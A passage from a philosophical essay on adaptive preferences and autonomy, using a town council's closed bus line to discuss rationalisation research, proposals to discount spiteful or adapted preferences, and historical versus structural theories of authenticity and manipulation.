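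This weakens one of the main reasons for thinking that dissonance causes people to adapt to what they can have, but it does not refute the idea that they adapt.

### Elections, tuition fees and water bottles

Studies of politics are closer to the fox's situation, because the outcome is not up to the person judging it. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, surveyed 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall in Palo Alto and Stanford University in the week before the 2000 American presidential election. Each survey began with one of five forecasts that the researchers had made up and attributed to a group of experts. The forecasts ranged from a 51 to 43 per cent victory for Al Gore to a victory for George W. Bush by the same margin. People then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be, from 1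 to 9.

Republicans rated Bush higher the more likely he seemed to win. They also rated Gore higher when he seemed likely to win, which Kay and colleagues call a sweet lemon reaction. Democrats rated Gore lower as his chances fell and Bush slightly higher as his chances rose, though the result for Bush was only marginally significant. People who supported neither party showed no significant change. Kay and colleagues report significance tests but not standardised effect sizes, and the test statistic printed for the Democrats' ratings of Bush does not match its stated p-value. The groups were also small, with 83 Republicans spread over five forecasts.

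An election forecast also shows what other voters think, so people in the first study may have been following the majority. In a second study, Kay and colleagues therefore told 203 Stanford students that the university's trustees saw a 20, 50 or 80 per cent chance of a change in tuition fees, which was either an increase or a decrease and either very large or small. Students rated a large increase as less undesirable the more likely it was, and a large decrease as less desirable the less likely it was. Their ratings of small changes did not depend on the odds. This fits the idea that people adapt only when they have something to lose, though students who heard that a large increase was likely might also have inferred that the university needed the money.

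Each participant saw only one forecast, so Kay and colleagues compared ratings between groups and did not observe any individual's rating change. Whatever the forecast, Republicans still thought Bush much more desirable than Democrats did. A Democrat who finds the prospect of a Bush presidency slightly less dreadful may still rank the two candidates as she did before.

Kristin Laurin's *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018) reports three field studies of real changes: a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco, a targeted smoking ban in Ontario, and the start of Donald Trump's presidency. In each case people rationalised the new state of affairs more in the days just after it began than in the days just before. New information is an unlikely explanation for the bottle ban, because everyone already knew it was coming and little can have changed within a few days except that it was now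 in force. That explanation is a little more plausible for a presidency, which begins with speeches and a great deal of news. However, Laurin notes in the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* that people often still intensely dislike the status quo.

How final a change seems may be part of the explanation. In the two studies in *Reactance versus rationalization*, people facing a restriction that was certain to take effect viewed it more favourably than a control group did and placed less value on the freedom they were about to lose. When the same restriction was not certain, people reacted in the opposite way. These studies are the closest to the fable because they measured how much people valued what they were losing as well as how they felt about the new arrangement. If the result holds for bus lines, the council could influence its own consultation by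 how it words the announcement. Residents told that the line had gone for good would care less about it than residents told that its future was under review, and the council would not have to wait a year for them to adapt.

### When the scale moves

Surveys can follow people through changes that no experimenter could arrange, such as illness or long poverty, but they leave more room for people to change how they use the scale. In the 1944 survey that Amartya Sen used, for example, widows near Calcutta rarely called their health poor. In the British Medical Journal in 2002, Sen also compared Indian states. People in Kerala lived longest and reported the most illness, while people in Bihar lived much shorter lives and reported far less. Sen argued that Keralans were better at recognising illness because they had better schools and more contact with doctors.

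Another explanation is that a population that lives longer contains more old people, who have more chronic illness. S. V. Subramanian and colleagues (2009) also used large national surveys from India to test whether deprivation teaches people not to notice bad health. If it does, poorer and less educated individuals should report less bad health, but in general they reported more. The widows may still have understated their illnesses, but deprivation does not reliably have this effect.

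Researchers can test whether groups use a rating scale differently by asking everyone to rate the same imaginary people. Gary King and colleagues (2004) asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in what their governments did. The Chinese respondents rated their own say higher, but they also gave higher ratings to the same fictional people. After the researchers corrected for this, the Mexicans' ratings of their own say were higher. The same method could show whether widows and widowers meant the same thing by "good" health, though it could not show whether the widows wanted to be healthier.

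To find out what people want, researchers have to ask what they would give up to get it. Dylan Smith and colleagues (2006) asked this of patients with a colostomy, an operation after which waste passes into a bag outside the body. These patients rated their quality of life about as highly as former patients whose colostomies had been reversed. Yet on average they said they would accept a shorter life to be rid of the colostomy. Their satisfaction had largely recovered, but this was not a sign that their preferences had adapted, because they still wanted what they had lost.

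Panel studies question the same people year after year, so they don't have to rely on memory. Richard Lucas (2007) followed 679 people in a German panel who became disabled, for an average of about seven years before and seven years after. Their life satisfaction dropped and recovered little. Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee (2008), using a British panel, found more recovery, roughly half of the drop for moderate disability and a third for severe disability. Adaptation is probably partial, which is less than people assume when they dismiss contented disabled people as having adapted. However, these averages do not settle Elizabeth Barnes's dispute with such people. The panels show what happens to adults who become disabled, not to people born deaf. A drop may also come from losing a job or friends, and a recovery may come from learning to live well rather than from expecting less.

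Tania Burchardt used ten years of data from the same British panel to study satisfaction with income. Among people with similar current incomes, those whose incomes had fallen were less satisfied than those whose incomes had stayed level, but those whose incomes had risen were no more satisfied. People seemed to get used to gains but to go on minding losses. Her data measure satisfaction rather than preferences, so the people with rising incomes may have raised their standards without wanting money any more than before.

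The asymmetry fits the fable poorly, because the fox gets over his loss at once. It fits Eva's case better than Ana's, since Eva never had a bus to lose. If bus lines are like incomes, the council should expect complaints from residents who remember the old service and few from Eva's street. It still could not tell which of the residents who did not complain had learned to expect little and which had never cared for buses.

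## Proposals to discount citizens' preferences

Even if the council could identify the residents who had learned to expect little, it would still have to decide how much their answers should count. Several theorists have argued that governments should disregard some preferences, or at least not take them at face value. Much of this debate began with a separate worry about people who want others to do badly.

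Bernard Williams imagined a small minority whom most citizens dislike so much that merely knowing it exists upsets them. A government that maximized total satisfaction might therefore remove the minority. R. M. Hare, a utilitarian, answered that such cases are unrealistic, because no actual Nazi's hatred of Jews was intense enough to outweigh their suffering. Chang (2000) replies in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* that the hatred need not be intense if enough people share it and there are few enough victims. He adds that milder prejudice could change the outcome of close decisions about segregation or immigration.

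### Preferences about how other people fare

Suppose a sixth resident, Gus, also says no. He never goes out in the evening, so the line would make no difference to his own life, but he doesn't want people from Eva's street in the town centre after dark.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not Gerald Dworkin, who wrote about autonomy) would call this an external preference, meaning one about which goods and opportunities other people should have. A personal preference is about a person's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities. In Ronald Dworkin's example, a white applicant to a law school that excludes black students may favour the exclusion because it improves his own chances, because he despises black people, or for both reasons.

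Ronald Dworkin thought that a defensible utilitarianism would count only personal preferences, meaning preferences about what one gets oneself. Much of utilitarianism's appeal comes from treating everyone's wishes equally. If it also counted preferences about what others get, a person's chance of getting a bus would depend on what other people think of her as well as on what they need for themselves.

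He also argued that utilitarians cannot consistently be neutral towards a Nazi who wants the preferences of Jews to count for less, since utilitarianism says that everyone's preferences count equally. Chang points out that this argument would also exclude preferences that people hold because they accept John Rawls's theory of justice, which is egalitarian but not utilitarian. The category of external preferences is also very wide, and includes the wish of a resident who never takes the bus but votes yes so that night-shift nurses can get home.

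Chang would instead count a person's moral beliefs when they shape what she wants for her own life, but not when they are about how others should live. If a government excluded the first kind too, he says, it would have to ignore the satisfaction that environmentalists get from recycling, and would even have a reason to make them recycle less.

The economist John Harsanyi originally proposed a narrower exclusion, of preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He thought that our obligations to other people rest on general goodwill, and that goodwill towards Gus can't oblige anyone to help him hurt Eva. In his view, Gus remains a member of the community, but the hostile part of his personality should not count. Harsanyi later accepted Ronald Dworkin's wider exclusion, but his first list suits the council better, because it would exclude Gus's reason but not concern for the nurses.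 The council would still have to recognise malice, and if Gus wrote on his form that he was worried about noise, nobody could tell from the form whether he was.

### What a preference is for and how it arose

Gus's preference is objectionable because of its content, whereas the doubts about Ana and Eva concern how they came to have theirs. Elster (1986), in *The Market and the Forum*, treats the first as a question of morality and the second as a question of autonomy. Gus may have thought carefully about the bus without anyone misleading him, and Elster sees no way to rule out in advance that spite could be autonomous. Conversely, someone who supports the bus only because her neighbours do may want something admirable for a reason that has little to do with her own judgement.

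Elster thinks both kinds of defect matter more in politics than in shopping, so the forum, as he calls politics, should not work like the market. We can let consumers have what they want to the extent that their choices affect only themselves. But voters choose arrangements that other people must live with, and Elster says those people may legitimately object if defective preferences decide the matter.

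This argument is more convincing about the content of preferences than about their origin. If Gus's hostility decides the question, Eva's neighbours have a complaint against him. It is less clear what complaint a nurse would have against Ana, who lost interest in the bus without knowing why. Dorsey would say that how Ana came to her preference does not matter in itself. But the nurse could fairly complain about the council if it cited Ana's answer as support for the closure that may have caused it.

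The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues from the origin of preferences in *Preferences and Politics* (1991). He opposes subjective welfarism, his term for the view that public action gets its authority only from people's private preferences. According to *Must Preferences Be Respected in a Democracy?*, a response to Sunstein, his target is an economic conception of government in which welfare is measured by what people are willing to pay and anything that looks like paternalism is suspect.

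Sunstein gives three grounds on which a democracy may decline to take existing preferences as given. First, citizens may make collective judgements that differ from their choices as consumers. A woman who drives everywhere may still vote for a good bus service, and the government may act on her vote. Second, people may have adapted to limited opportunities or unjust conditions. Third, some choices, such as those of an addict, seem worthwhile one at a time but make a person's life worse over the years. Only the second ground clearly depends on where a preference came from. Under the first, the government may follow people's judgements as citizens over their choices as consumers without finding fault with any preference.

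### Laundering by a person's own standards

In *Laundering preferences*, first published in 1986, Goodin (1995) looks for reasons to disregard a person's preference that are, in some sense, acceptable to that person. He thinks utilitarians have turned too quickly to rights for protection against nasty preferences, because they treat a preference as a bare ranking and ignore the person's reasons for it and what else she wants.

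Some of Goodin's reasons for discounting preferences are familiar. People's choices can misrepresent their preferences, and a smoker who keeps trying to stop may prefer not to want cigarettes. Goodin thinks such second-order preferences may also be implicit in a person's other plans and commitments, which could justify disregarding a driver's refusal to wear a seat belt.

Another reason is reciprocal forbearance. Gus may want to decide who comes into the town centre, and Eva's neighbours may have opinions about who should live on Gus's road. Each side would do well to give up its meddlesome preference if the other does the same.

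Goodin's most ambitious argument is that a sadist's own preferences imply a preference for public policy to respect human dignity. Humiliating a person satisfies a sadist more than kicking a dog, he argues, only because people have a recognised dignity that dogs lack. But a sadist could want other people to recognise his victims' dignity and still want the government to make an exception for him. The argument also barely applies to Gus, who wants only to keep people out, not to humiliate them.

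Because these reasons depend on a conflict within the person, they give little basis for discounting adaptive preferences. Ana and Eva do not wish that they wanted the bus, and neither has an obvious commitment that requires a bus. Goodin could disregard their answers only by finding an implicit preference that they would probably not recognise as theirs.

### Excluding, discounting and asking for a defence

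A government that distrusts a preference can ignore it, give it less weight, or ask the person to defend it in public.

Suppose the restored bus line is worth 6 points to each of ten people on Eva's street, while 200 people like Gus each dislike it by 1 point, and nobody else is affected. If everything counts, the total is 60 − 200 = −140, and the line stays closed. If the council excludes the dislike, the total is 60 however many people share it, and the line reopens. If the council gives the dislike a tenth of its normal weight, the total is 60 − 20 = 40, and the line also reopens. But with 700 people like Gus, the discounted total is 60 − 70 = −10, and the line stays closed. Chang makes the same point about Hare's example: even if the Nazis' preferences were discounted, there would still be some ratio of Nazis to Jews that justified genocide.

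Someone who thinks that malice gives no reason for a policy should exclude malicious preferences completely. Giving a preference less weight makes more sense when the doubt is about whether it is good evidence of what would benefit someone. If the council thinks there is an even chance that an answer reflects adaptation, it might reasonably rely on that answer less when it estimates how much good a bus would do. It couldn't discount votes in the same way without giving some citizens half a vote.

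Goodin distinguishes input filters, which keep a preference out of the calculation, from output filters, which rule out certain results whatever people want. Rights mostly work as output filters. Goodin prefers input filters because he thinks a government that counts degrading preferences shows disrespect even if it never acts on them.

But Goodin's practical proposal is much milder. The British House of Commons forbids disrespectful use of the monarch's name in debate, and he would extend that sort of courtesy to citizens, so that nobody could offer a racist justification for a law in the chamber. Legislators could still vote according to their constituents' preferences, even if those preferences were racist. Goodin concedes that this would be little more than a polite fiction, but he thinks it would protect people's self-respect.

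A public debate already restricts reasons in this way. Elster observes that nobody can argue in public that the town should adopt a plan just because it is good for him. He has to appeal to the common good, and over time he may come to care about it. Elster warns others who share this view not to explain the change by dissonance reduction, which does not tend to produce autonomous preferences and is how he explains why the fox decides the grapes are sour. To show that the setting matters, Goodin cites anthropologists who studied village meetings in Thailand. Villagers often voted differently on public works from how they had said they would, and community-oriented values became more important during the deliberations. This might show that villagers set aside their selfish preferences, or only that they noticed what everyone else thought. Elster also worries about conformity, and would trust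 a democratic decision more if a minority had voted against it.

Having to give public reasons would probably constrain Gus, who could hardly tell a meeting why he objects. The council would learn much less about Ana, who would say that the buses were always late. The requirement would also disadvantage Eva because, as Elster notes, the people who meet a demanding standard of participation come disproportionately from privileged groups. Asking people to defend their preferences is gentler than excluding them, but if the council ignored everyone who didn't come to the meeting, it would in effect be excluding them.

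### Who decides, and against whom

Elster states a strong objection to all such proposals. Even if spiteful and adaptive preferences are undesirable, power-seeking people would misuse any institution for eliminating them, and it would do more harm than the preferences themselves. He replies that censorship is not the only alternative to counting preferences as they stand, because public discussion can change them. He does not claim that discussion could replace voting entirely, since time for discussion always runs out.

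Goodin, in another chapter of the same book, trusts officials more. He argues that they can sometimes judge people's interests better than the people themselves, because officials do not need to save face by adapting. If they judge badly, voters can remove them. He wants officials to do what the public will eventually approve, even where the public does not want it yet.

Both arguments are weakest when the issue is adaptation. The council closed the bus line, so it does have a reputation to protect, and it may be tempted to conclude that the residents who complain have defective preferences. Later approval is supposed to keep officials honest, but the same evidence that raises concern about adaptation makes that approval poor evidence that they were right. People rationalise new arrangements once they are in force, as they did with San Francisco's ban on plastic water bottles.

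A test of where preferences come from is also easy to use against opponents. Supporters of the bus can say that people like Ana have adapted to its absence. A later council that wants to save money can say that passengers like the bus only because they got used to a subsidised one. Both claims may be partly true, and each side can look for causes only behind the preferences it dislikes. In the American South, officials used literacy tests, which sounded neutral, to keep black citizens from voting, and literacy is easier to check than whether someone's lack of interest in buses is autonomous.

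Tests of a preference's content can be abused too, since officials can call any inconvenient opinion malicious. But a rule against a certain kind of preference applies to everyone who has it, whereas a test of a preference's origin lets officials treat two people differently when they want the same thing for the same stated reason.

### Equal standing

Ronald Dworkin called counting external preferences a form of "double counting", because Eva would lose out to her neighbours' contempt as well as their needs. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that leaving these preferences out looks like undercounting, since it denies equal concern to the people who have them. Chang agrees that the original phrase begs the question, because Gus's wish seems to be counted twice only to someone who has already decided that it shouldn't count. Dworkin later said that he meant the phrase to summarise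 his argument, not to make it.

Goodin, following Harsanyi, answers that everyone's preferences count, but not every preference a person has. This seems fair to Gus, because the council would still listen to him about noise, taxes and his own safety, and it would set aside the same wish if anyone else had it. He can also reconsider the wish.

Discounting is a much worse answer in Eva's case, because the council would be disregarding her only view about the bus on account of a childhood she can't change. The people most likely to have adapted are those who have had the fewest opportunities, so discounting preferences because of how they were formed would exclude the views of the people it was meant to help. Uma Narayan makes a similar objection to treating oppressed women as dupes. If people should have an equal vote because of their equal status, as Kolodny and others think, citizens don't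 have to show that they formed their opinions in a respectable way before their votes count, and most couldn't show this anyway.

Ronald Dworkin's own solution leaves every vote to be counted. He recognised that nobody can tell from a vote how much of it is personal and how much external, so he wanted individual rights to rule out in advance the kinds of decision that external preferences would probably settle. A town charter could forbid the council to withhold a service from a street because of who lives there, and Gus could then vote as he pleased. Goodin would object that the town still counts a degrading wish, which is true, but discarding some residents' votes after inspecting their motives seems a greater insult. The charter would do less for someone in Ana's position, because it is not obvious what right a town violates when people lose interest in something it has taken away.

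### Leaving preferences alone

Sunstein argues that a government is not neutral when it responds to these objections by taking every preference as it finds it, because laws and institutions already shape what people want. He points out that giving someone a legal entitlement often makes her value it more than she would have if the law had given it to somebody else, and the law has to give it to somebody. A council that treats today's answers as given is therefore relying partly on the effects of its own earlier decision to close the line.

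This is a good reply to the claim that the council doesn't influence residents' preferences as long as it only counts their answers. But it doesn't settle whether the council should restore the line, because restoring it would also shape preferences. After five years, some residents would have jobs and friendships that depended on the line, and they would vote to keep it. Their votes would not prove that restoring it had been right, just as Ana's vote now does not prove that closing it was right.

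It does follow that a government should not defend a decision by citing preferences that the decision itself produced. The council can follow this rule without judging anyone's psychology or taking away anyone's vote, because it only has to defend the closure on other grounds, such as cost and the number of people who used the bus before. The rule would not apply to Gus's "no", since the council did not create his prejudice. It might well apply to Eva's, if her sense that buses were never for people like her comes from an earlier council's decision not to run them down her street.

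## Historical accounts, from 1991

Ann and Beth are equally talented philosophers in the same university department. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves it. Beth has thought carefully about how she wants to live and has decided that there is more to life than philosophy. Their dean wants her to be more like Ann. When he can't persuade her, he secretly hires brainwashers, who remove the values that compete with hard work and give her Ann's instead. Beth now spends her evenings in the office and enjoys them. When she thinks about her priorities, she approves of them as fully as Ann approves of hers.

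Alfred Mele published this story in his 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*. Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, calls such pairs psychological twins and thinks they may be the most compelling reason to care how people acquired their values. If a preference is a person's own whenever she endorses it on reflection, Ann's and Beth's preferences are equally their own, because nothing in their present states of mind distinguishes them. Yet most people feel that Beth's new priorities are the dean's rather than her own.

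People who trust this feeling usually hold a historical account, on which whether a person's preference is their own depends on how they acquired it. On a structural account, such as Frankfurt's, it depends only on the person's present state of mind. Gerald Dworkin had already appealed to history in his condition of procedural independence, but he did not say which histories are acceptable.

### Christman's three conditions

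In his 1991 article *Autonomy and Personal History*, John Christman set three conditions for being autonomous with respect to a desire. Mele (1993) quotes them in *History and Personal Autonomy*.

The main condition is that the person did not resist the development of the desire when she paid attention to it. If she never paid attention, the condition is that she would not have resisted if she had. Beth had already rejected the dean's arguments, so she would surely have fought his brainwashers. Ann was delighted when she noticed that she was becoming absorbed in her work.

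Christman also requires that the lack of resistance not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection. If the brainwashers had sedated Beth first, she might have watched them calmly, but her calm would not have met this requirement.

Finally, the person's reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. A man who notices that he drinks more every month, but tells himself that wine is good for the heart, does not meet this condition, even though he has attended to the process without resisting it.

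Because these conditions concern how a desire developed, a person can meet them and still dislike the desire. Christman therefore avoids the problem he had raised for Frankfurt, that autonomous people might have to approve of everything in themselves. A desire can also fail the conditions without a manipulator. Suppose Ana had noticed, in the months after the closure, that she was losing interest in the bus. Her "no" is her own if she would have been relieved, but not if she would have been furious with herself for letting the council off so lightly. Colburn's test could give a different result, since it depends on whether her preference would survive the explanation now, and she might be amused today by something that would have made her angry then.

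Preferences formed in childhood are much harder to fit into a historical account. Eva formed her idea of who buses are for at perhaps five, and five-year-olds do not examine how their tastes are developing. A five-year-old who did would be so unlike Eva that her reaction would be a poor guide to Eva's. We could instead imagine the adult Eva looking back, but she would judge her upbringing by the standards it gave her.

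The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that historical accounts can avoid this problem, which they share with endorsement accounts. Its *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* offers one reply, that approval doesn't count if a person gives it under conditions that effectively prevent reflection, and that the victims of oppression whom philosophers usually imagine may well live under such conditions. This reply works for a girl whose parents punished her whenever she asked why. It works less well for Marilyn Friedman's obedient wife, whose parents may have encouraged her to reflect, as long as she started from the principle that wives obey.

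### After the preference has formed

Mele objected in 1993 that a desire can develop in the right way and still not be autonomous. He imagines Alice, an addiction specialist, who decides after careful thought to make herself a heroin addict so that she can study addiction at first hand. Once addicted, she concludes that the experiment is more dangerous than she had realised, but finds that she cannot stop wanting the drug. Her craving developed with her full approval, so by Christman's conditions it is still autonomous, although she now wants to be rid of it. Mele therefore proposed that a person has a desire autonomously only if she can shed it or does not rationally judge that she should.

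Christman told Mele in correspondence that he wanted to require rationality in the present as well as during the desire's development. That wouldn't obviously help with Alice, whose judgement is rational but who can't carry it out. In his published reply, *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), Christman conceded that he had focused too narrowly on desires.

Weimer thinks Mele's addition is still too weak. He describes another addict, who has the willpower to quit as soon as she judges it best, but whose addiction prevents her from ever considering whether quitting is best. She meets Mele's condition but is as stuck as Alice. Weimer therefore adds a requirement, adapted from Richard Arneson, that a person must remain disposed and able to review a value rationally when new evidence warrants it.

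Weimer holds that being unable to give up a value is not in itself a defect. Martin Luther reportedly told the assembly at Worms that he could do no other, and nobody thinks this means his convictions were not his own. But suppose that the evening before, somebody had shown Luther reliable evidence that a rebellious translator had inserted the biblical passages on which his views rested. If Luther had been incapable of taking this in, Weimer would begin to doubt that he was in control of his convictions.

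### Christman's later test

In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), Christman no longer asked whether a person would have resisted. Quante's *Autonomous by default* (2012) sets out the test that replaced this question, which applies to a person's basic values and commitments. She must be competent to act on the value and able to reflect on it critically. She must also be someone who would not be alienated from the value if she reflected on it at length, without distortion, under a variety of conditions and with an adequate description of how she came to have it. Christman defines alienation as feeling and judging that the value can't be part of an acceptable story of one's life.

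A man might learn that his parents joined their church only to get him into its school. He might laugh and go on believing, or he might find that he can't say the prayers any more. On Christman's test, his faith is his own in the first case and probably not in the second. For his faith to be his own, he doesn't have to approve of what his parents did or be wholehearted about the church. Alienation is stronger than a lack of enthusiasm, because it involves wanting to repudiate the value.

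Quante argues that "alienation" is as ambiguous as "identification" was. If mild unease counts, the test is as demanding as the one Christman rejected, since most people are uneasy about something in themselves. If only deep alienation counts, the test is too weak, because it excludes only people who can't present even a minimally settled sense of themselves to others. Most ordinary inner conflict falls between these extremes. Quante prefers theories of autonomy with what he calls a default-and-challenge structure, in which we treat people as autonomous unless there is a specific reason for doubt.

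Weimer's objection is more damaging. The later test depends on the judgment of the present Beth, who, if she saw a full record of the brainwashing, would judge it by Ann's values and might well thank the dean. The 1991 test concerned the earlier Beth, whom the dean could not persuade. Christman could answer that no acceptable life story includes having one's mind rewritten. But converts often describe an abrupt change that they did not choose and regard as the best thing that ever happened to them. Another problem, which Christman himself raises in *Autonomy, Self Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, is that requiring a capacity for self-reflection seems to assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve.

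### Mele on bypassing

Mele's own theory in 1995 was about control. A value is not authentically a person's own if she is "compelled" to have it, in a technical sense that has two conditions. First, she acquired the value in a way that bypassed her capacities for controlling her mental life, such as her ability to assess and revise her values rationally. Second, this bypassing left her practically unable to shed the value, meaning that her own psychology prevents her from bringing about the conditions under which she could shed it, and those conditions will not arise in any other way.

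He allows two exceptions. Bypassing doesn't matter if the person arranged it herself, as Colburn's man does when he hires an expert in hidden persuasion. It also doesn't matter if she has or once had other values that would support her identifying with the new one, unless those values are themselves unsheddable and came from bypassing she did not arrange. If the dean's brainwashers had found that Beth already longed to be a workaholic, they would only have sped up the change.

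Mele's account gives the right result for Ann and Beth, but Weimer points out that it gives the wrong one for Alice, who brought about her own addiction and so is not compelled in Mele's sense. According to Cyr's *Review of Alfred Mele's Manipulated Agents*, Mele has since dropped unsheddable values from his proposed conditions for moral responsibility.

In one of Mele's newer cases, Sally was once petty and somewhat cruel, but she worked hard on her character and became one of the kindest people on Earth. While she sleeps, psychologists replace her values. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George. The desire surprises her, but she thinks it over, sees no good reason not to act on it, and kills him. That night the psychologists restore her old values. Mele judges that Sally isn't morally responsible for the killing, and Cyr notes that most participants in experiments with similar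 cases seem to agree. Mele's explanation relies heavily on who Sally was the day before, when killing George was not even an option for her and she deserved much of the credit for being that sort of person.

### Frankfurt's reply

Frankfurt accepts that Sally is to blame, a conclusion historical theorists find incredible. In *Manipulated Agents*, a review of Mele's book, Wenzel quotes Frankfurt's remark that if someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire, as far as moral responsibility is concerned "it really does not matter how he got that way".

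Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on higher-order desires. He thinks we blame people for the ill will their actions express. A woman who kills George because she wants him dead shows how little his life matters to her, and his family can see this without knowing where she got her values. *Quality of will and radical value reversals* offers a compromise in which a sudden reversal of values may reduce a person's blame but does not remove it.

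These replies are about blame, and the council isn't trying to blame anyone. Talbert may well be right about Sally, since malice is still malice when someone else has implanted it. But the authority of a preference depends on whether other people have reason to defer to it, and "this is how she has chosen to live" is a poor reason if the dean chose it for her. Beth's colleagues could blame her for being short with students who interrupt her work and still deny that her long hours are her own decision.

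Another argument for the structural view applies to autonomy as much as to blame. In *Carving a Life from Legacy*, Cyr (2018) points out that nobody controls the character she starts life with. If people could act freely only from characters they controlled, nobody could freely take the first step in shaping her character, and nobody would ever become free. So people must be able to act freely from characters they did not control, and Cyr concludes that manipulated people can do so too.

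He illustrates this with Greg Egan's story *Reasons to Be Cheerful*. Mark, who has brain damage, receives a neural network based on the brains of four thousand dead men, and can adjust his tastes with an imaginary slider. Mark uses it to fall in love with a customer in the bookshop where he works, then wonders whether he really chose her himself. He decides that everyone makes a life out of what other people have left them, and that he has only had to face the details more starkly.

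Cyr's argument is very strong against anyone who holds that people must have made their own values. David Zimmerman calls this a positive historical condition. A negative one, such as Mele's, requires only that certain things have not happened to a person. The dean bypassed Beth's capacity to revise her settled values, whereas a baby has no settled values to override. The fact that nobody chooses their first values doesn't show that this difference is irrelevant.

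### An adult without a past

One way philosophers test whether a person's history matters is to imagine somebody who has none. Mele (2019), in *Instant Agents, Minutelings, and Radical Reversals*, describes instant agents, who come into being all at once as adults with full psychological profiles. A minuteling is an instant agent who lives for only a minute and does something morally significant in that time.

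Suppose an exact duplicate of Ann came into existence by chance this morning. She loves philosophy for the same reasons as Ann and has false memories of coming to love it. If people have to develop their values to own them, the duplicate's preferences are not hers. That seems harsh, since she can explain her preferences perfectly well. Mele's negative condition does not have this result, because there was no earlier person whose capacities anyone could have bypassed. Christman's question of whether she would have resisted the development of her desires hardly makes sense, because they didn't develop.

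The comparison with Beth is awkward for historical theorists. If the duplicate's values are her own, then nothing about those values or how they fit together prevents a person from owning them. Beth has the same values, so the problem with hers must lie in what they replaced. A structural theorist can agree that the dean did Beth a terrible wrong but deny that this makes her values any less her own. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (2019) draws a similar distinction between being wronged and being responsible. In its example, a student drops out of a camping trip after neuroscientists secretly brainwash her into caring more about her studies. The neuroscientists have clearly wronged her, but philosophers disagree about whether her friends may blame her for letting them down.

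The disagreement matters in practice if somebody offers to reverse the procedure and Beth, who now knows everything, says that she would rather stay as she is. A structural theorist would take her at her word. A historical theorist would say that her refusal expresses the implanted values, and would presumably have to ask what the earlier Beth would have wanted. The historical theorist seems right the day after the brainwashing. But if Beth has spent ten years writing books she is proud of and has had many chances to reconsider, restoring her old values against her will would look very much like what the dean did. Weimer argues only that a value with a good origin can stop being one's own, but his requirement of continuing review also suggests how a value with a bad origin might become one's own in time.

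### From the laboratory to an ordinary upbringing

Derk Pereboom's four-case argument, from his 2001 book *Living Without Free Will*, challenges both Frankfurt's account and the historical accounts. In every case Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons, and his desires and reflection meet the conditions that Frankfurt and others have proposed for responsibility. In the first case, neuroscientists control his reasoning from moment to moment with something like a radio. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly much of the time. In the third, his family and community trained him to reason that way when he was too young to prevent it. In the fourth, Plum is an ordinary man, but everything that happens, including his reasoning, is the inevitable result of earlier causes.

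Pereboom thinks that Plum is obviously not responsible when the neuroscientists control him by radio, and that no step after that makes a relevant difference. He concludes that the ordinary Plum is not responsible either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism* gives the general form of the argument: manipulated people are not responsible for what they do, and people whose actions are causally determined do not differ from them in any relevant respect.

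Mele's idea of bypassing distinguishes the radio-controlled Plum from the ordinary one. It applies less easily to the programmed Plum, who had no capacities for control to bypass when the neuroscientists programmed him. In that respect he is more like the duplicate in the library than like Beth. Mele treats such cases separately, under the name "original design". In his best-known example, a demon called Diana creates a human zygote so that the man it becomes, Ernie, will commit a particular crime thirty years later. Wenzel reports that people's intuitions about Ernie vary with how powerful his creator is, and that Mele hasn't made up his mind.

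A historical theorist can try to distinguish manipulation from ordinary upbringing in at least two ways. The first appeals to purpose, since the neuroscientists intended to make Plum selfish and ordinary causes have no intentions. But Plum might have been just as selfish if his programming had been a laboratory accident. The second appeals to the damage manipulation does. Sripada, in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, describes a dispute about why people find manipulated agents unfree. Incompatibilists, who think that nobody is free if everything is determined, say such agents lack ultimate control over their actions. Many compatibilists say manipulation damages people's psychological capacities. If the compatibilists are right, a childhood that leaves a person able to question what she learned differs from one that does not, although both have causes.

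Pereboom's conclusion about blame should not be extended to the authority of preferences, since all preferences have causes. But his sequence of cases does show that pointing to a person's "upbringing" does little to settle whether their preferences are authentic, since the trained Plum and Eva both had one.

### What makes an influence manipulative

On many historical accounts, a preference is authentic only if manipulation did not produce it. In *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, Hyun (1999) defines authentic values partly as those whose causal history is free of coercion and manipulation. Such an account must define manipulation without referring to authenticity, or it will be circular in the same way as Elster's.

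Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum described manipulation as hidden influence in their 2018 work on online manipulation. A shopping site might learn that a customer buys more when she is lonely, and show her shoes at midnight without her knowing why. Their category is broader than Colburn's covert influence, since the customer might learn the site's methods and still buy the shoes for the same reason.

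Manipulation doesn't seem to have to be hidden, though. Suppose Ana's sister sighs and says, "Don't worry about me on Thursdays, I'm used to being alone." Ana knows what her sister is doing and goes to see her anyway. Most people would still call the sister's remark manipulative.

Robert Noggle's 1996 account explains why. He thinks beliefs, desires and emotions have standards. For example, beliefs should fit the evidence, and guilt should be in proportion to what one has done. Manipulating someone means trying to make her fall short of these standards, as the manipulator understands them. If Ana's sister is perfectly happy on Thursdays and wants Ana to feel guiltier than she should, she is manipulating her. If the sister is miserable and Ana has been neglecting her, the sigh may just draw Ana's attention to something that ought to bother her. Because the manipulator's own standards are the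 ones that count, someone who sincerely applies bad standards isn't manipulating on Noggle's account, even if he is a preacher who terrifies children because he thinks terror is the correct response to hell.

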